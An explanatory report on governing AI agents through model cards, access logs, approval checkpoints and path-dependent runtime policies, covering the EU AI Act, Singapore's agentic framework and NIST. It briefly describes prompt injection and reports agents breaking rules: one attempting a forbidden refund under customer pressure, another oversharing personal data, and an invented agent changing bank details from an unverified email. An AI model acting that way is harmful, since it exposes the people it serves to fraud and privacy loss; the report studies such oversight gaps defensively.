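# Can model cards, access logs and human approval govern AI agents?

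## Model cards, access logs and approval checkpoints: what each one records

An AI agent is a system in which a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) chooses a series of actions and uses tools to carry them out to complete a task. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers, fill in web forms and update business records. Because an agent acts on real accounts and data, an organisation that deploys one needs ways to limit what it can do and to find out afterwards what it did.

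Most organisations rely on three instruments to govern AI agents. Model cards and similar documents describe what a model is for, how its developer tested it and where its limits lie. Access logs record which account tried to use which resource, when, and whether the system allowed it. Approval checkpoints make the agent stop until a person agrees to the next step, which is usually called having a "human in the loop". Critics say that all three describe the model or the platform, and that the work itself, from the request to the finished result, remains hard to review.

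### How an agent carries out a task

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes an agent as a system that receives a task in everyday language and then executes actions, with a language model determining their content, order and number during the run. In ordinary business software, by contrast, a programmer fixes the sequence of steps in advance.

A language model by itself produces only text. Developers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in software that gives it a goal and a list of tools, such as a database query, a web search or an email account. The model writes a plan, or just a first step, as a request to use one of the tools. The software executes the request and adds the result to the model's next input. The model then makes another request, and the loop continues until the model gives a final answer or the software stops it.

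In one example from Kaptein and colleagues, an agent is told to prepare a quarterly report. It may read the customer database, query the finance system, fetch competitors' prices from the web, draw charts and email the result. If the finance system lacks the figures for March, the model can revise its plan and look for them in a spreadsheet, even though no programmer specified that step.

An agent's execution path is the sequence of steps it takes on one task. Each step has an action type (a call to the language model, the use of a tool, a handover to another agent), an input and an output. The same agent may take different paths on the same task, and Kaptein and colleagues have seen paths ranging from a handful of steps to thousands. The output of an early step becomes part of the input to later ones, so a sentence in an email the agent reads near the start can determine where it sends money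 at the end.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 agents that met four conditions. Each had to work with little supervision, pursue a broad goal (in practice, make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions), be able to change things on a computer, and handle vague instructions across related tasks. These conditions exclude chatbots that only converse.

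### Model cards and system cards

Model cards are older than today's agents. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018; usually cited as 2019, after its January 2019 conference) proposed them at a time when buyers learned about a model's errors after release, from the people it harmed. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and her later work with other researchers showed disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. Such models came with little or no documentation of their performance or suitable uses.

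"Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposes a record of one to two pages with nine sections. The first two give basic details (developer, date, version, type of model, licence) and the intended use, including uses that are out of scope. The next two cover the factors that may affect performance, such as lighting or the age of the people in a photograph, and the metrics. Two more describe the evaluation data and the training data. The seventh reports results by group and by combinations of groups, and the last two cover ethical considerations and caveats. One of the paper's two worked examples is a card for a program that detects smiles in photographs. It gives "fun applications" such as cartoon smiles as the intended use and rules out detecting emotion. It also reports that the program's "smiling" labels were wrong more often for older men than for other groups.

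Mitchell and colleagues intended model cards for developers, policymakers, organisations deciding whether to adopt a model, and people affected by its output. These readers want to know whether a model suits a given purpose and how well it works for different people. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card's value depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and they doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading ones. They recommended cards as one tool among many, alongside third-party audits.

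A finished product rarely consists of one model. In February 2022 Meta published a prototype of a broader document, the system card, for the software that ranks posts in its Instagram feed. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) explains that a model card was too narrow because the same image classifier may help flag harmful posts in one system and recommend posts in another. *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues, 2022), the technical paper behind the prototype, proposes an overview of a system's components, how they interact and how the system uses data. Meta also warned that a system card goes out of date because the system keeps changing, and suggested time stamps as a partial answer.

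The term soon spread beyond Meta's format. *System Cards for AI-Based Decision-Making for Public Policy* (2022) paired it with an accountability benchmark for public-sector systems. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, released with the model in March 2023, credited both model cards and system cards as inspiration. It treated measures around the model, such as use policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse, as part of the "system". Large developers now commonly use the term for the safety report that accompanies a new model.

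An agent-specific system card covers the agent as well as the model inside it. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), published in January, is an early example. Operator ran errands such as ordering groceries in a web browser, by interpreting screenshots and using the buttons and menus on the page. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), published in July for Operator's successor, lists the agent's tools, the main risks and the safeguards against each risk. The risks include prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or other text that the agent will read, and mistakes such as buying the wrong product. The card also reports that in one test the agent asked for the user's confirmation in 91% of the cases that called for it, a figure that OpenAI regards as an underestimate, and in 100% of the cases that involved completing a financial transaction. The University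 of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* lists three other agents that had their own cards at the end of 2025: OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

Cards have also grown. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, runs to more than 200 pages and reports tests in seven areas. About thirteen of those pages deal specifically with agentic safety, including how often the model refuses malicious coding tasks and how well it resists prompt injection while browsing. The developer writes such a card around the time of release and may correct it later. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is dated June 9 and lists corrections dated June 11, including fixes to several charts that had the wrong model name.

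All this testing happens before a customer's task exists. A model card can show how often an agent asked for confirmation across a set of test purchases, but it cannot record a purchase the agent later made for a particular company. According to *Policy Cards* (2025), existing cards describe how a developer trained or tested a system, but not how the system must behave under the legal and contractual constraints of its deployment. The paper proposes a further kind of document to hold those rules.

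### Access logs and traces

The *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (2023) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, defines a log as a record of events on an organisation's computing assets. Radack explains in *Log Management* that the systems' own software and applications record the entries automatically.

The content of access logs is fairly standard. Control AU-3 in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue of safeguards, covers what an audit record must contain. Tarleton State University's *AU-3* lists the six items: the type of event, when it occurred, where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and the identity of the people or things involved. These records are meant to let an organisation trace actions to individual users and hold them accountable, a purpose stated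 most plainly in an older version of a related NIST requirement, which CSF Tools' *03.03.02* reprints.

An access log records requests for resources. When an account tries to open a file or change a database entry, the system compares the request with the account's permissions, allows or refuses it, and adds a line to the log. Security staff can later use those lines to find out whether an outsider got in or an employee opened files without permission. The permissions also constrain agents, since an agent without permission to send email cannot send any. But Kaptein and colleagues point out that in most implementations the check ignores what the agent did a minute earlier.

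A trace is a step-by-step record of the messages, tool calls and results in one agent run. A complete trace lists every step on the execution path in order, with its action type, input and output. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry describes a trace of all the agent's activity alongside the model's visible reasoning. Staufer and colleagues found that some other products show users a summary of the reasoning without the detailed tool calls.

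Suppose an agent opens a customer's file and then sends the customer an email. The file server logs the account, the file name, the time and the result "allowed". The mail server adds a line to a separate log. Neither line contains the customer's original question or the passage in the file that the model relied on for its answer. A full trace has both steps, along with the text that went into and came out of the model. But the trace covers only this run, so if a colleague changed the same file ten minutes earlier, the evidence is in the file server's log. The systems that the agent uses write the access logs, while the agent's own software normally writes the trace, so an investigator who suspects that software will want both.

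### Approval checkpoints

Model cards and access logs only record information, but an approval checkpoint can also prevent an action, because the agent has to wait for an answer. The simplest checkpoint records the text of the request, the name of the person who answered, the answer and the time.

In the most familiar form of checkpoint, a person approves individual actions. Staufer and colleagues report that command-line agents for programmers ask before they edit a file or run a command, while browser agents with checkpoints use them only for high-risk steps such as logging in and paying. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to ask before it completes an action that affects the outside world, such as making a purchase or sending an email. The user can then look at what the agent has done so far and correct or redirect it.

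A person can instead approve a plan. The agent lists its proposed steps and takes none of them until somebody agrees. The reviewer sees the whole task at once, but the model may revise the plan after an unexpected result. A person can also read and approve the final output, such as a report, a draft contract or finished code, before it goes out. This suits work in which nothing takes effect until the last step. If the agent changes records along the way, the reviewer sees the result only after those changes have been made.

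Some products add live supervision. OpenAI describes a "watch mode" for ChatGPT agent, in which the agent pauses on a sensitive site, such as an email or bank account, whenever the user becomes inactive or leaves the conversation. OpenAI still listed watch mode and confirmations on its help pages in 2026 and warned that they do not remove all risk.

What triggers a checkpoint has to be decided in advance, either by the developer during training, as with ChatGPT agent, or by the customer when building an agent. Breeze, part of HubSpot's business software, requires approval by default, but the builder can change this setting. Agents that start automatically after an event can run in the background without approval. The trigger can be a threshold, such as a sum of money, or a request outside the agent's agreed scope. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy*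 (2026) objects that such triggers can come too late. An agent drafting a report may search, judge the results, fetch data and delegate the formatting in one continuous cycle, and it may have made the important choices before it reaches the threshold.

Kaptein and colleagues similarly point out that the person approving an action decides only whether that specific action is acceptable when the agent proposes it. Something may already have gone wrong earlier. Whether people look carefully when they approve is a separate, empirical question.

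### An invented example: invoice 1182

The following case is invented. A company gives an agent access to its accounts mailbox, its supplier database and its payment system, and instructs it to pay the approved supplier invoices that fall due this week. The run goes as follows:

1. The agent lists the approved invoices and finds number 1182, for $48,000.
2. It searches the mailbox for messages about the invoice and reads an email, apparently from the supplier, with new bank details.
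3. It replaces the account number in the supplier record.
4. It queues a payment of $48,000 to the account now on record.
5. It sends a manager an approval request with the text "Pay invoice 1182".

The manager recognises the invoice, knows that the company owes the money, and approves. The payment goes out.

The email may be genuine, since suppliers do change banks. It may come from a criminal posing as the supplier, a common form of invoice fraud. Nobody at the company has checked, and the manager does not know there was anything to check.

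| Instrument | What it recorded | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Model card or system card | Accurate information on intended uses, limits and test results | This task, including the email |
| Access log | The agent's account read the mailbox, changed the supplier record and queued a payment, all with permission | Whether anyone confirmed the new bank details with the supplier |
| Approval checkpoint | The manager agreed to "Pay invoice 1182", with the time | The change of account number shortly before |

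Each instrument did roughly what its designers intended. In a table of common controls for agents, Stanford Law School's *From Logging to Transparency* (2026) lists disclosure documents as serving transparency and accountability; logging as serving accountability, safety and security; and human approval as serving safety and fundamental rights. Checking a supplier's bank details is an accounting procedure, and nobody in this company had connected it to any of these three controls.

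A differently placed checkpoint would have helped, so the example counts against this particular checkpoint but does not show that approval in general is useless. If the company had required approval for every change to bank details, the manager would have been asked to approve this change at step 3. A fuller request at step 5, with the words "to a new account, changed today because of an email", might have worked as well. Approval of the plan at the start would probably not have helped, because the agent had not yet read the email and the plan contained no change of account.

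A trace would have contained the email, the old account number and the new one, but someone would still have had to open the trace before the money left. If the company requires employees to phone a supplier before changing its bank details, the trace might not include that rule, so a reader who didn't know it could go through all five steps and notice nothing odd.

In this report, a task is *reviewable* if someone who did not run it can establish, in reasonable time, what the agent did, on whose authority, and whether it did the work properly. If an auditor picks out invoice 1182 a month later, they can probably reconstruct what happened by matching entries from three systems. The authorization for the payment is on file under the manager's name. There is none on file for the change of bank details, though confirming that takes some searching. The auditor cannot tell whether the change was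 proper without calling the supplier.

A task can be done correctly and still not be reviewable. If the email was genuine, the company paid the correct supplier the correct sum, but the task still could not be reviewed from its records. How much time is "reasonable" for a review depends on the work. An afternoon may be acceptable for one payment of $48,000, but hardly for each of four hundred small ones.

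## What laws and official frameworks require

The European Union's AI Act has binding rules on all three instruments, but only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. The invoice-paying agent in the example above would probably not be one of them. Singapore has published guidance specifically for agents, which any organisation can adopt. In the United States, NIST offers a voluntary framework for managing AI risk in general.

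### Which systems the AI Act covers, and from when

The Act's high-risk category has two parts. Annex III lists sensitive uses, and National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples. Annex I covers AI used as a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally count as high-risk, but one that writes software usually would not, even if both run on the same model. Even in an Annex III area, the provider can sometimes conclude that its system poses no significant risk, as long as it documents that assessment.

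These rules do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days before that date. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The Omnibus attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities.

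Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, as are later units of the same type and model. Public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed significantly. Developers often replace the model underlying an agent. If that counts as a significant change, many agents will lose the exemption quickly.

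The Omnibus did not change the articles on logging, human oversight or deployers' duties. It mentions "Agentic AI" in a new list of codes for the outside bodies that assess high-risk systems before sale. The codes determine which technologies each body is competent to assess, and add no duty to record what an agent does.

### Technical documentation: Article 11 and Annex IV

The Act divides most duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. The European Commission's *Article 11* requires the provider to write the technical documentation before release and keep it up to date. This documentation is meant to let national authorities and assessment bodies check whether the system complies, whereas a model card is a public document.

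The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires much more than the nine sections of the original model card. The provider must describe the system's purpose, architecture, training data and interactions with other software, including other AI systems. The provider must also include test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible, and an assessment of the human oversight the system needs. Smaller firms may use a simplified form.

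Signed reports and an official reader partly address the worry of Mitchell and colleagues that a model card's honesty depends on whoever writes it. But the file still describes a product. Annex IV requires a description of changes to the system "through its lifecycle", meaning from one version to the next. The file does not cover individual jobs the agent did for customers.

Companies that provide general-purpose models, the kind on which most agents run, must separately document the model itself, including the tasks it is meant to perform, according to *Annex 11 Technical Documentation Referred to in Article 53(1), Point (a)*, a reprint of the text by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. That duty has applied since August 2025, but the Act's rules for high-risk systems do not yet apply.

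### Logs: Articles 12, 19 and 26

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The stated aim is "a level of traceability of the functioning" that suits the system's intended purpose. The logs must capture events relevant to identifying when the system may present a risk or has been substantially modified, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring in use.

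For most systems, Article 12 does not list what a log entry must contain, so either a bare list of tool calls with times or a full trace might satisfy it. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, the log must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result.

Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their own control. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* sets out the provider's duty, and the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's. Both must keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

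Both duties concern the logs that the high-risk system itself generates. On a plain reading, the six-month rule does not cover the access logs of the mail servers and databases that an agent uses. If a deployer relies on a provider's cloud service, the provider may also control most of the agent's own log.

### Human oversight: Articles 14 and 26

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires a system to be designed so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. The provider must supply the system so that overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output and stop it safely. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output "in any particular situation". These abilities are required "as appropriate and proportionate", and oversight measures should match the system's risk and autonomy.

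Article 14 does not require human approval before an agent acts. A provider could meet it with a dashboard, alerts and a stop button. The exception is again remote biometric identification, where no one may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for police, border, migration and asylum work where it would be disproportionate.

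The article also requires that overseers be enabled to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that this focuses on providers and does too little about design and context, which also cause the bias. They also think a duty of awareness would be difficult to enforce. A provider can show that it put a warning in the manual, but an inspector would have trouble proving that a reviewer had the warning in mind when making a particular decision.

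Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. It must also tell people when a system in the Annex III areas makes or helps make decisions about them.

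### Singapore's framework for agents

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), is guidance that organisations are not legally required to follow. Version 1.5, published on 20 May 2026 and updated on 5 June, incorporates feedback from more than 60 companies. Because IMDA wrote the framework for agents, it is much more specific than the AI Act about individual actions.

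IMDA starts from the position that "continuous human oversight over all agent workflows becomes impractical at scale". It therefore recommends approval at selected points:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare or law;
- irreversible actions, such as deleting data permanently, sending messages or making payments;
- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median;
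- limits set by the user, such as a maximum purchase price.

The change of bank details in the invoice example would plausibly count as editing sensitive data.

Requests for approval should be short and clear and should state the risk, because few people can make sense of a long raw log. However, whoever shortens a request has to decide what to leave out, and may omit a detail the reviewer needs. For complex work, the reviewer may do better to edit the agent's plan than to answer yes or no. For high-risk actions, an organisation can demand a written justification. If the approval system fails or nobody is available, the default should be to refuse.

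One of IMDA's case studies shows how Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, limits the number of approval requests. It reads files without asking. Approval to edit files lasts for one session, and approval to run a shell command can last permanently for a project or command. If a later command resembles an approved one but looks riskier, the agent can be made to ask again. Tencent's example is a command that used to fetch a web page and now also writes an unexpected file. Asking less often means relying on software to detect such commands.

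IMDA also recommends regular audits of the oversight itself. The AI Act has no equally concrete provision for this. An organisation can measure how often reviewers reject or modify an agent's actions and how long they take to respond. A very low rejection rate may mean that reviewers are approving actions without checking them, and very short response times may indicate fatigue. But an agent that seldom errs would produce the same low rejection rate, so the auditor would still need to examine a sample of approved actions.

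The framework recommends logging each step of an agent's workflow and its exchanges with other agents, in a form that nobody can delete. Because the volume of such logs makes them hard to use, it advises organisations to give priority to high-risk activities such as payments and database changes. In a trial by Google and several Singapore agencies, an agent filling in applications for social assistance often included unnecessary personal details. In its logged reasoning, the agent sometimes judged the details relevant or assumed it had to include everything it had received. Elsewhere IMDA cautions that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions, so such a finding gives the developer a possible cause to test.

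The framework also recommends that organisations give each agent its own identity, tied to a supervising agent, a person or a department, and record whether it acted independently or for a named user. Users should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company, describes a strict version for payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital authorisation stating which employee records the agent may access, the limits on expense claims and the maximum total transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against this authorisation, and a tamper-proof ledger records each step, including blocked ones. The case study describes the design and reports no independent test results, but it shows that a company can tie written authority to one run of one job.

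### NIST's voluntary guidance

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, before agents were common in business. It divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Its recommended outcomes include documented processes for human oversight, monitoring of the system's behaviour in production, and a plan for incidents after release that includes ways to appeal against or override the system. Each organisation decides how to achieve them. The framework does not specify which agent actions need approval or what a trace should contain.

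In August 2025, NIST proposed a series of "overlays" that adapt its catalogue of security controls to particular uses of AI. It planned one overlay for single agents and another for systems of several agents. One control in the catalogue, AU-3, lists what an audit record must contain. US federal agencies must apply the catalogue to their systems, while private companies can choose to. Such security controls can help establish which account did what, but they are not designed to establish whether a hiring decision or a refund was right.

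### Does the law look only at models?

Most of the duties in these laws and frameworks apply to a system or an organisation, and several concern individual actions. Critics sometimes claim that current governance describes models and ignores the work they do, but that is not true of these texts.

| Provision | Attaches to | What it reaches in a single task |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Annex XI | The model | Nothing |
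| AI Act, Article 11 and Annex IV | The system | Nothing |
| AI Act, Article 12 | The system | Relevant events, with fixed contents only for remote biometric identification |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The system and its overseers | The ability to override or reverse a particular output |
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26(6) | The provider and the deployer | The system's own logs, for at least six months |
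| AI Act, Article 26(2) and (5) | The deployer | A duty to act if monitoring reveals a risk or serious incident |
| Singapore, checkpoints | The organisation and the single action | Approval of selected actions |
| Singapore, audits of oversight | The organisation | Individual approvals, largely as statistics |
| Singapore, logging and identity | The system and the organisation | Each step, and whom the agent acted for |
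| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | The organisation | Nothing specific |

Read broadly, the AI Act also covers how a system handles individual cases. Article 12 requires the system's functioning to be traceable in a way that suits its purpose. For a system that screens job applicants, functioning means what it does with each application, so a log that nobody can use to follow one rejected application hardly suits that purpose. Article 14 supports this reading, since a person cannot sensibly reverse an output in a particular situation without finding out how it came about.

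The text also gives good support to a narrower reading. The purposes listed in Article 12 all concern risks from the system and the monitoring of its operation, not the justification of individual decisions. Lawmakers did require a record of each use for remote biometric identification, and Article 26 requires an entry in the police file each time software is used to identify people from recordings after the event. One can argue that they would have written the same requirement for hiring or credit if they had wanted it.

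I find this second argument weaker than it looks.

The biometric fields are a minimum for one kind of system and do not narrow the general logging duty for others. What a log must contain may become clearer soon, because the Act provides for technical standards and Commission guidelines on these articles, and either could specify it. Until then, providers might keep anything from full traces to a list of tool calls, depending on how they weigh caution against cost.

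### Compliance with an unreviewable task

Some organisations will believe they comply but fall short of even the narrow reading. An article published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies point to an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. It recommends evidence that includes a named reviewer, the reviewer's authority to decide, the trigger for stepping in and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. Most mid-sized companies have policies on keeping logs, but they often cannot prove that those policies cover the AI system in question or that anyone knows how to retrieve the entries.

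A company can also do all of this properly and still have a task that nobody can review. In another invented case, a company uses a hiring agent in 2028. The provider's technical file is complete. The log records every tool call with its time and outcome, and the company keeps it for six months. A trained personnel officer can stop the agent and override any rejection.

The agent opens a job description in a shared folder and an application for a warehouse manager's post, then rejects the applicant for lacking a forklift licence. The officer sees the reason, finds it plausible and approves the rejection. The company had dropped the licence requirement, but the job description was out of date. A colleague corrects the file the following week.

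Two months later the applicant complains. The reviewer finds log entries for the job description, the application and the rejection, along with the officer's approval. The job description now in the folder doesn't mention a licence. The reviewer needs to know whether the agent invented the requirement or correctly applied an old one, because only the first is the agent's fault and the two problems need different fixes. The reviewer cannot tell, because the log does not contain the text that the agent read.

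This company has complied with Article 12 if the article is read narrowly, but may not have if it is read broadly, because the rejection can't be traced from its log. If the applicant had complained after eight months, the company might already have deleted the log, unless an authority had decided that hiring required a longer retention period.

Outdated source documents also cause problems for real agents. Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company in one of IMDA's case studies, built an agent that answers security questionnaires and found that it gave inaccurate answers when its document store held expired versions. The company added version numbers and expiry dates so that the agent would use only current documents. If the hiring agent's log had recorded which version of the job description it used, the reviewer could have settled the complaint by looking up the old file.

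## The argument for governing the task instead of the model or platform

The company that paid invoice 1182 had a model card, access logs and a manager's approval. The company with the hiring agent had a complete technical file as well. Neither could show afterwards whether its agent had done the work properly. Critics of the three instruments see a general pattern in such cases. Their argument runs as follows:

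1. The model chooses an agent's steps during the run, so nobody can inspect the full sequence beforehand.
2. Whether a step is acceptable can depend on the steps before it.
3. A model card describes a component, an access log lists single accesses, and an approval covers a single moment.
4. All three can therefore be in order while the task is not.

Kaptein and colleagues set out most of this argument. Salas (2026), in *Correct Is Not Governed*, adds that "task correctness and governed execution are different properties." For example, an agent may choose the right action based on an expired waiver, and a test of the outcome alone would count that as a success. Salas calls work "governed" only if its provenance can be inspected, from the authority behind a decision to the effects of later changes.

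Invoice 1182 is enough to prove this modest conclusion, because one example shows that such a thing can happen. The example does not show that an organisation should govern tasks instead of models or platforms. That would be justified only if such cases were common or expensive and controls on the task caught them at an acceptable cost. Kaptein and colleagues themselves recommend keeping prompts, permissions, content filters and human approval as layers of defence, and consider each one useful but incomplete.

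### How much an agent's steps vary

An ordinary payroll program can also do things in the wrong order, but a reviewer can read it once, correct it and rely on it from then on. If an agent takes a new path each time, one review before release does not cover the later runs.

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured this variation by giving six models the same 19 office tasks ten times each, for a total of 1,140 runs. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same request, so any difference between runs came from the model. To compare two runs, Yagubyan counted the changes needed to turn one list of tool names into the other, relative to the length of the longer list. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average was 0.87. The details the models passed to the tools, such as dates and search phrases, matched less well, at 0.69. For deliberately vague requests,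 such as help with preparing for tomorrow's meetings, the two scores fell to 0.79 and 0.52.

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) covers 8,000 runs of four models on identical inputs. The average number of different action sequences per task ranged from 2.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.2 for Llama 3.1 70B. Such counts can exaggerate the variation because, as *GraphACM* (2026) points out, they treat two sequences as different even if one merely has an extra action.

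These experiments used models that developers have since replaced, and Yagubyan's tasks were short, with even the hard ones averaging about three tool calls. The experiments show that agents vary and that clear instructions reduce the variation, but they don't provide a reliable estimate of how much a current agent would vary on a long task or how much clear instructions would help.

Both experiments also kept the input fixed, whereas the invoice agent went wrong because of an email that nobody had expected. A perfectly repeatable agent would have read the same email and changed the same account every time. The argument therefore depends only on the claim that an agent's steps vary with what it encounters during the run, which is part of the definition of an agent, and it holds even without random variation. How far a particular agent strays from the usual path has to be measured. For a narrow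 job with clear instructions, the developer may be able to test most of the likely paths before release and publish the results in a system card.

Checking an agent's consistency is also a poor substitute for checking its work. In Yagubyan's experiment, 90.2% of runs were correct when the order of tools was stable, compared with 61.2% when it was not, while variation in the details made no significant difference. Yagubyan therefore suggests comparing an agent's first two tool calls with those of a reference run, since 60% of divergences began there. On invoice 1182, the first two calls correctly listed the approved invoices and searched the mailbox. Comparing them with a reference run would not have shown whether the payment was fraudulent, because that depended only on the account number.

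### Rules that depend on the path

Kaptein and colleagues express the dependence on earlier steps mathematically. They write an execution path as P = (s₁, s₂, …, sₙ), where each s is a step. A policy is a function

π(A, P, s, Σ)

where A is the agent, P is its path so far, s is the step it proposes to take next, and Σ (sigma) is a shared record of relevant facts about the organisation's other agents. The result is a number between 0 and 1, the probability that the proposed step would violate the policy. The same inputs must always produce the same number, so that an auditor can recompute the decision later.

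An ordinary permission check is a special case of this function that uses only the agent's identity and the type of step. It returns 0 if the agent is allowed to take that type of step and 1 if it is not.

A rule based only on the agent and its proposed step cannot always distinguish a routine payment from a suspicious one. Suppose the same agent, in two separate runs, proposes to pay $48,000 to a supplier's account ending in 4471. In the first run, the account has been on record for two years. In the second, the agent entered it a minute ago because of an email. The rule has the same inputs in both runs, so it must either block the routine payment or allow the suspicious one. More detail about the payment would not help, because the runs differ only in their history.

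A suitable rule for the invoice agent would be "no payment to an account changed during the same task without independent confirmation". Written as a policy, it returns 1 if all of these conditions hold, and 0 otherwise:

- the proposed step is a payment to some account;
- an earlier step in the run entered that account in the supplier's record;
- no step since then records that someone confirmed the account with the supplier through a separate channel.

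When the agent proposes to change the account number at step 3, the policy returns 0, because the agent is not yet proposing a payment. When it proposes to queue the payment at step 4, the policy returns 1, and the software can either block the payment or pause the run and send the manager a request that mentions the new account. The permission check returns 0 at both steps. The software can keep a short list of accounts that the agent has changed and nobody has confirmed, so it does not have to reread the whole path each time.

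However, a rule can take the path into account and still miss the problem. One of Kaptein and colleagues' sample policies requires a person's approval somewhere in the path before a high-risk agent takes an external action. The payment of invoice 1182 satisfies that policy because the manager approved it before the money left. The bank-details rule, by contrast, works because whoever wrote it knew about invoice fraud.

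Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, tested rules of this kind on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. One rule required the agent to confirm a customer's identity before doing anything else. Without enforcement, Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with the rules in 77.4% of cases and GPT-5 in 83.7%. The researchers then added software that checks each proposed tool call against the rules and makes the model try again if the call would break one. Compliance rose to 100% for both models. The share of tasks completed while following the rules also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. So path rules don't have to make an agent less useful, at least where someone has written the right ones.

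### When the database can hold the history

Another rule in the same benchmark, similar to the invoice case, requires refunds to go to the original payment method or an existing gift card. When a simulated customer insisted on a refund to a PayPal account, Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted it, even though its instructions contained the rule. Kamath and colleagues prevented this with software that compared the proposed payment method with the one on record for the order and did not search the path.

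The invoice company could do something similar by adding the date of the last account change and the name of the person who confirmed it to each supplier record. The payment system would then refuse to pay any unconfirmed account. This is an ordinary check on the current state of a database, and it also covers changes made in last week's run or by a human clerk, which the "same task" rule would miss. The payment system could now distinguish the two payments to account 4471 because the database would keep the relevant part of their histories.

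The claim that access control ignores history is true of many products but not of access control in general. In the early 1990s, Thomas and Sandhu argued in *Towards a task-based paradigm for flexible and adaptable access control* for basing access control on long-lived tasks instead of individual users and files. Basin and colleagues (2012) mention history-based access control as a standard example of a policy that software can enforce by monitoring a program as it runs.

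Basin and colleagues also summarise Schneider's finding, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, that a monitor can enforce only rules whose violation shows up at a definite point in the sequence of actions. A monitor can therefore enforce "Never pay an unconfirmed account", but not "Tell the supplier about the payment eventually", because the agent could always do it later. To enforce that duty, the company has to set a deadline or check for the message before anyone closes the task.

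### What needs evidence

The two payments to account 4471 are enough to show, without an experiment, that whether a step is acceptable can depend on earlier steps. Determining how often real agents break path rules, and how much damage results, does require evidence. Kaptein and colleagues present no experiments, and two of them work at Kyvvu, a company that builds software to enforce such rules.

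The claim about the three instruments is true by definition for model cards, because a model card cannot describe a task that does not exist yet. Whether it is true for logs and approvals depends on what organisations record and what reviewers receive. A log can cover a whole run if the organisation keeps full traces, and an approval can cover more than one moment if the reviewer receives a readable account of what led up to it. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that a person who sees the accumulated context can exercise judgement that no policy function can match.

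### The lifecycle of an agent and the lifecycle of the work

Many proposals for governing AI promise to cover the "lifecycle", usually that of the agent or the service. Prakash, Lind and Sisodia (2026), in *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare*, want hospitals to control how agents are "registered, authorized, monitored, updated, and retired". *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) divides the lifecycle of a service into design, deployment, operation and evolution. IMDA refers to the "agent lifecycle", and Stanford Law School to the "application lifecycle". The lifecycle of the work instead covers one task from request to closure.

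| | Lifecycle of the agent | Lifecycle of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Begins with | Registration of the agent and its owner | A request from someone entitled to make it |
| Continues with | Permissions, monitoring and updates | Plan, execution, checking and correction |
| Ends with | Retirement of the agent and withdrawal of its credentials | Evidence that the task is complete |
| For invoice 1182 | The agent has an owner, a current version and valid permissions | The payment went out and nobody had confirmed the account |

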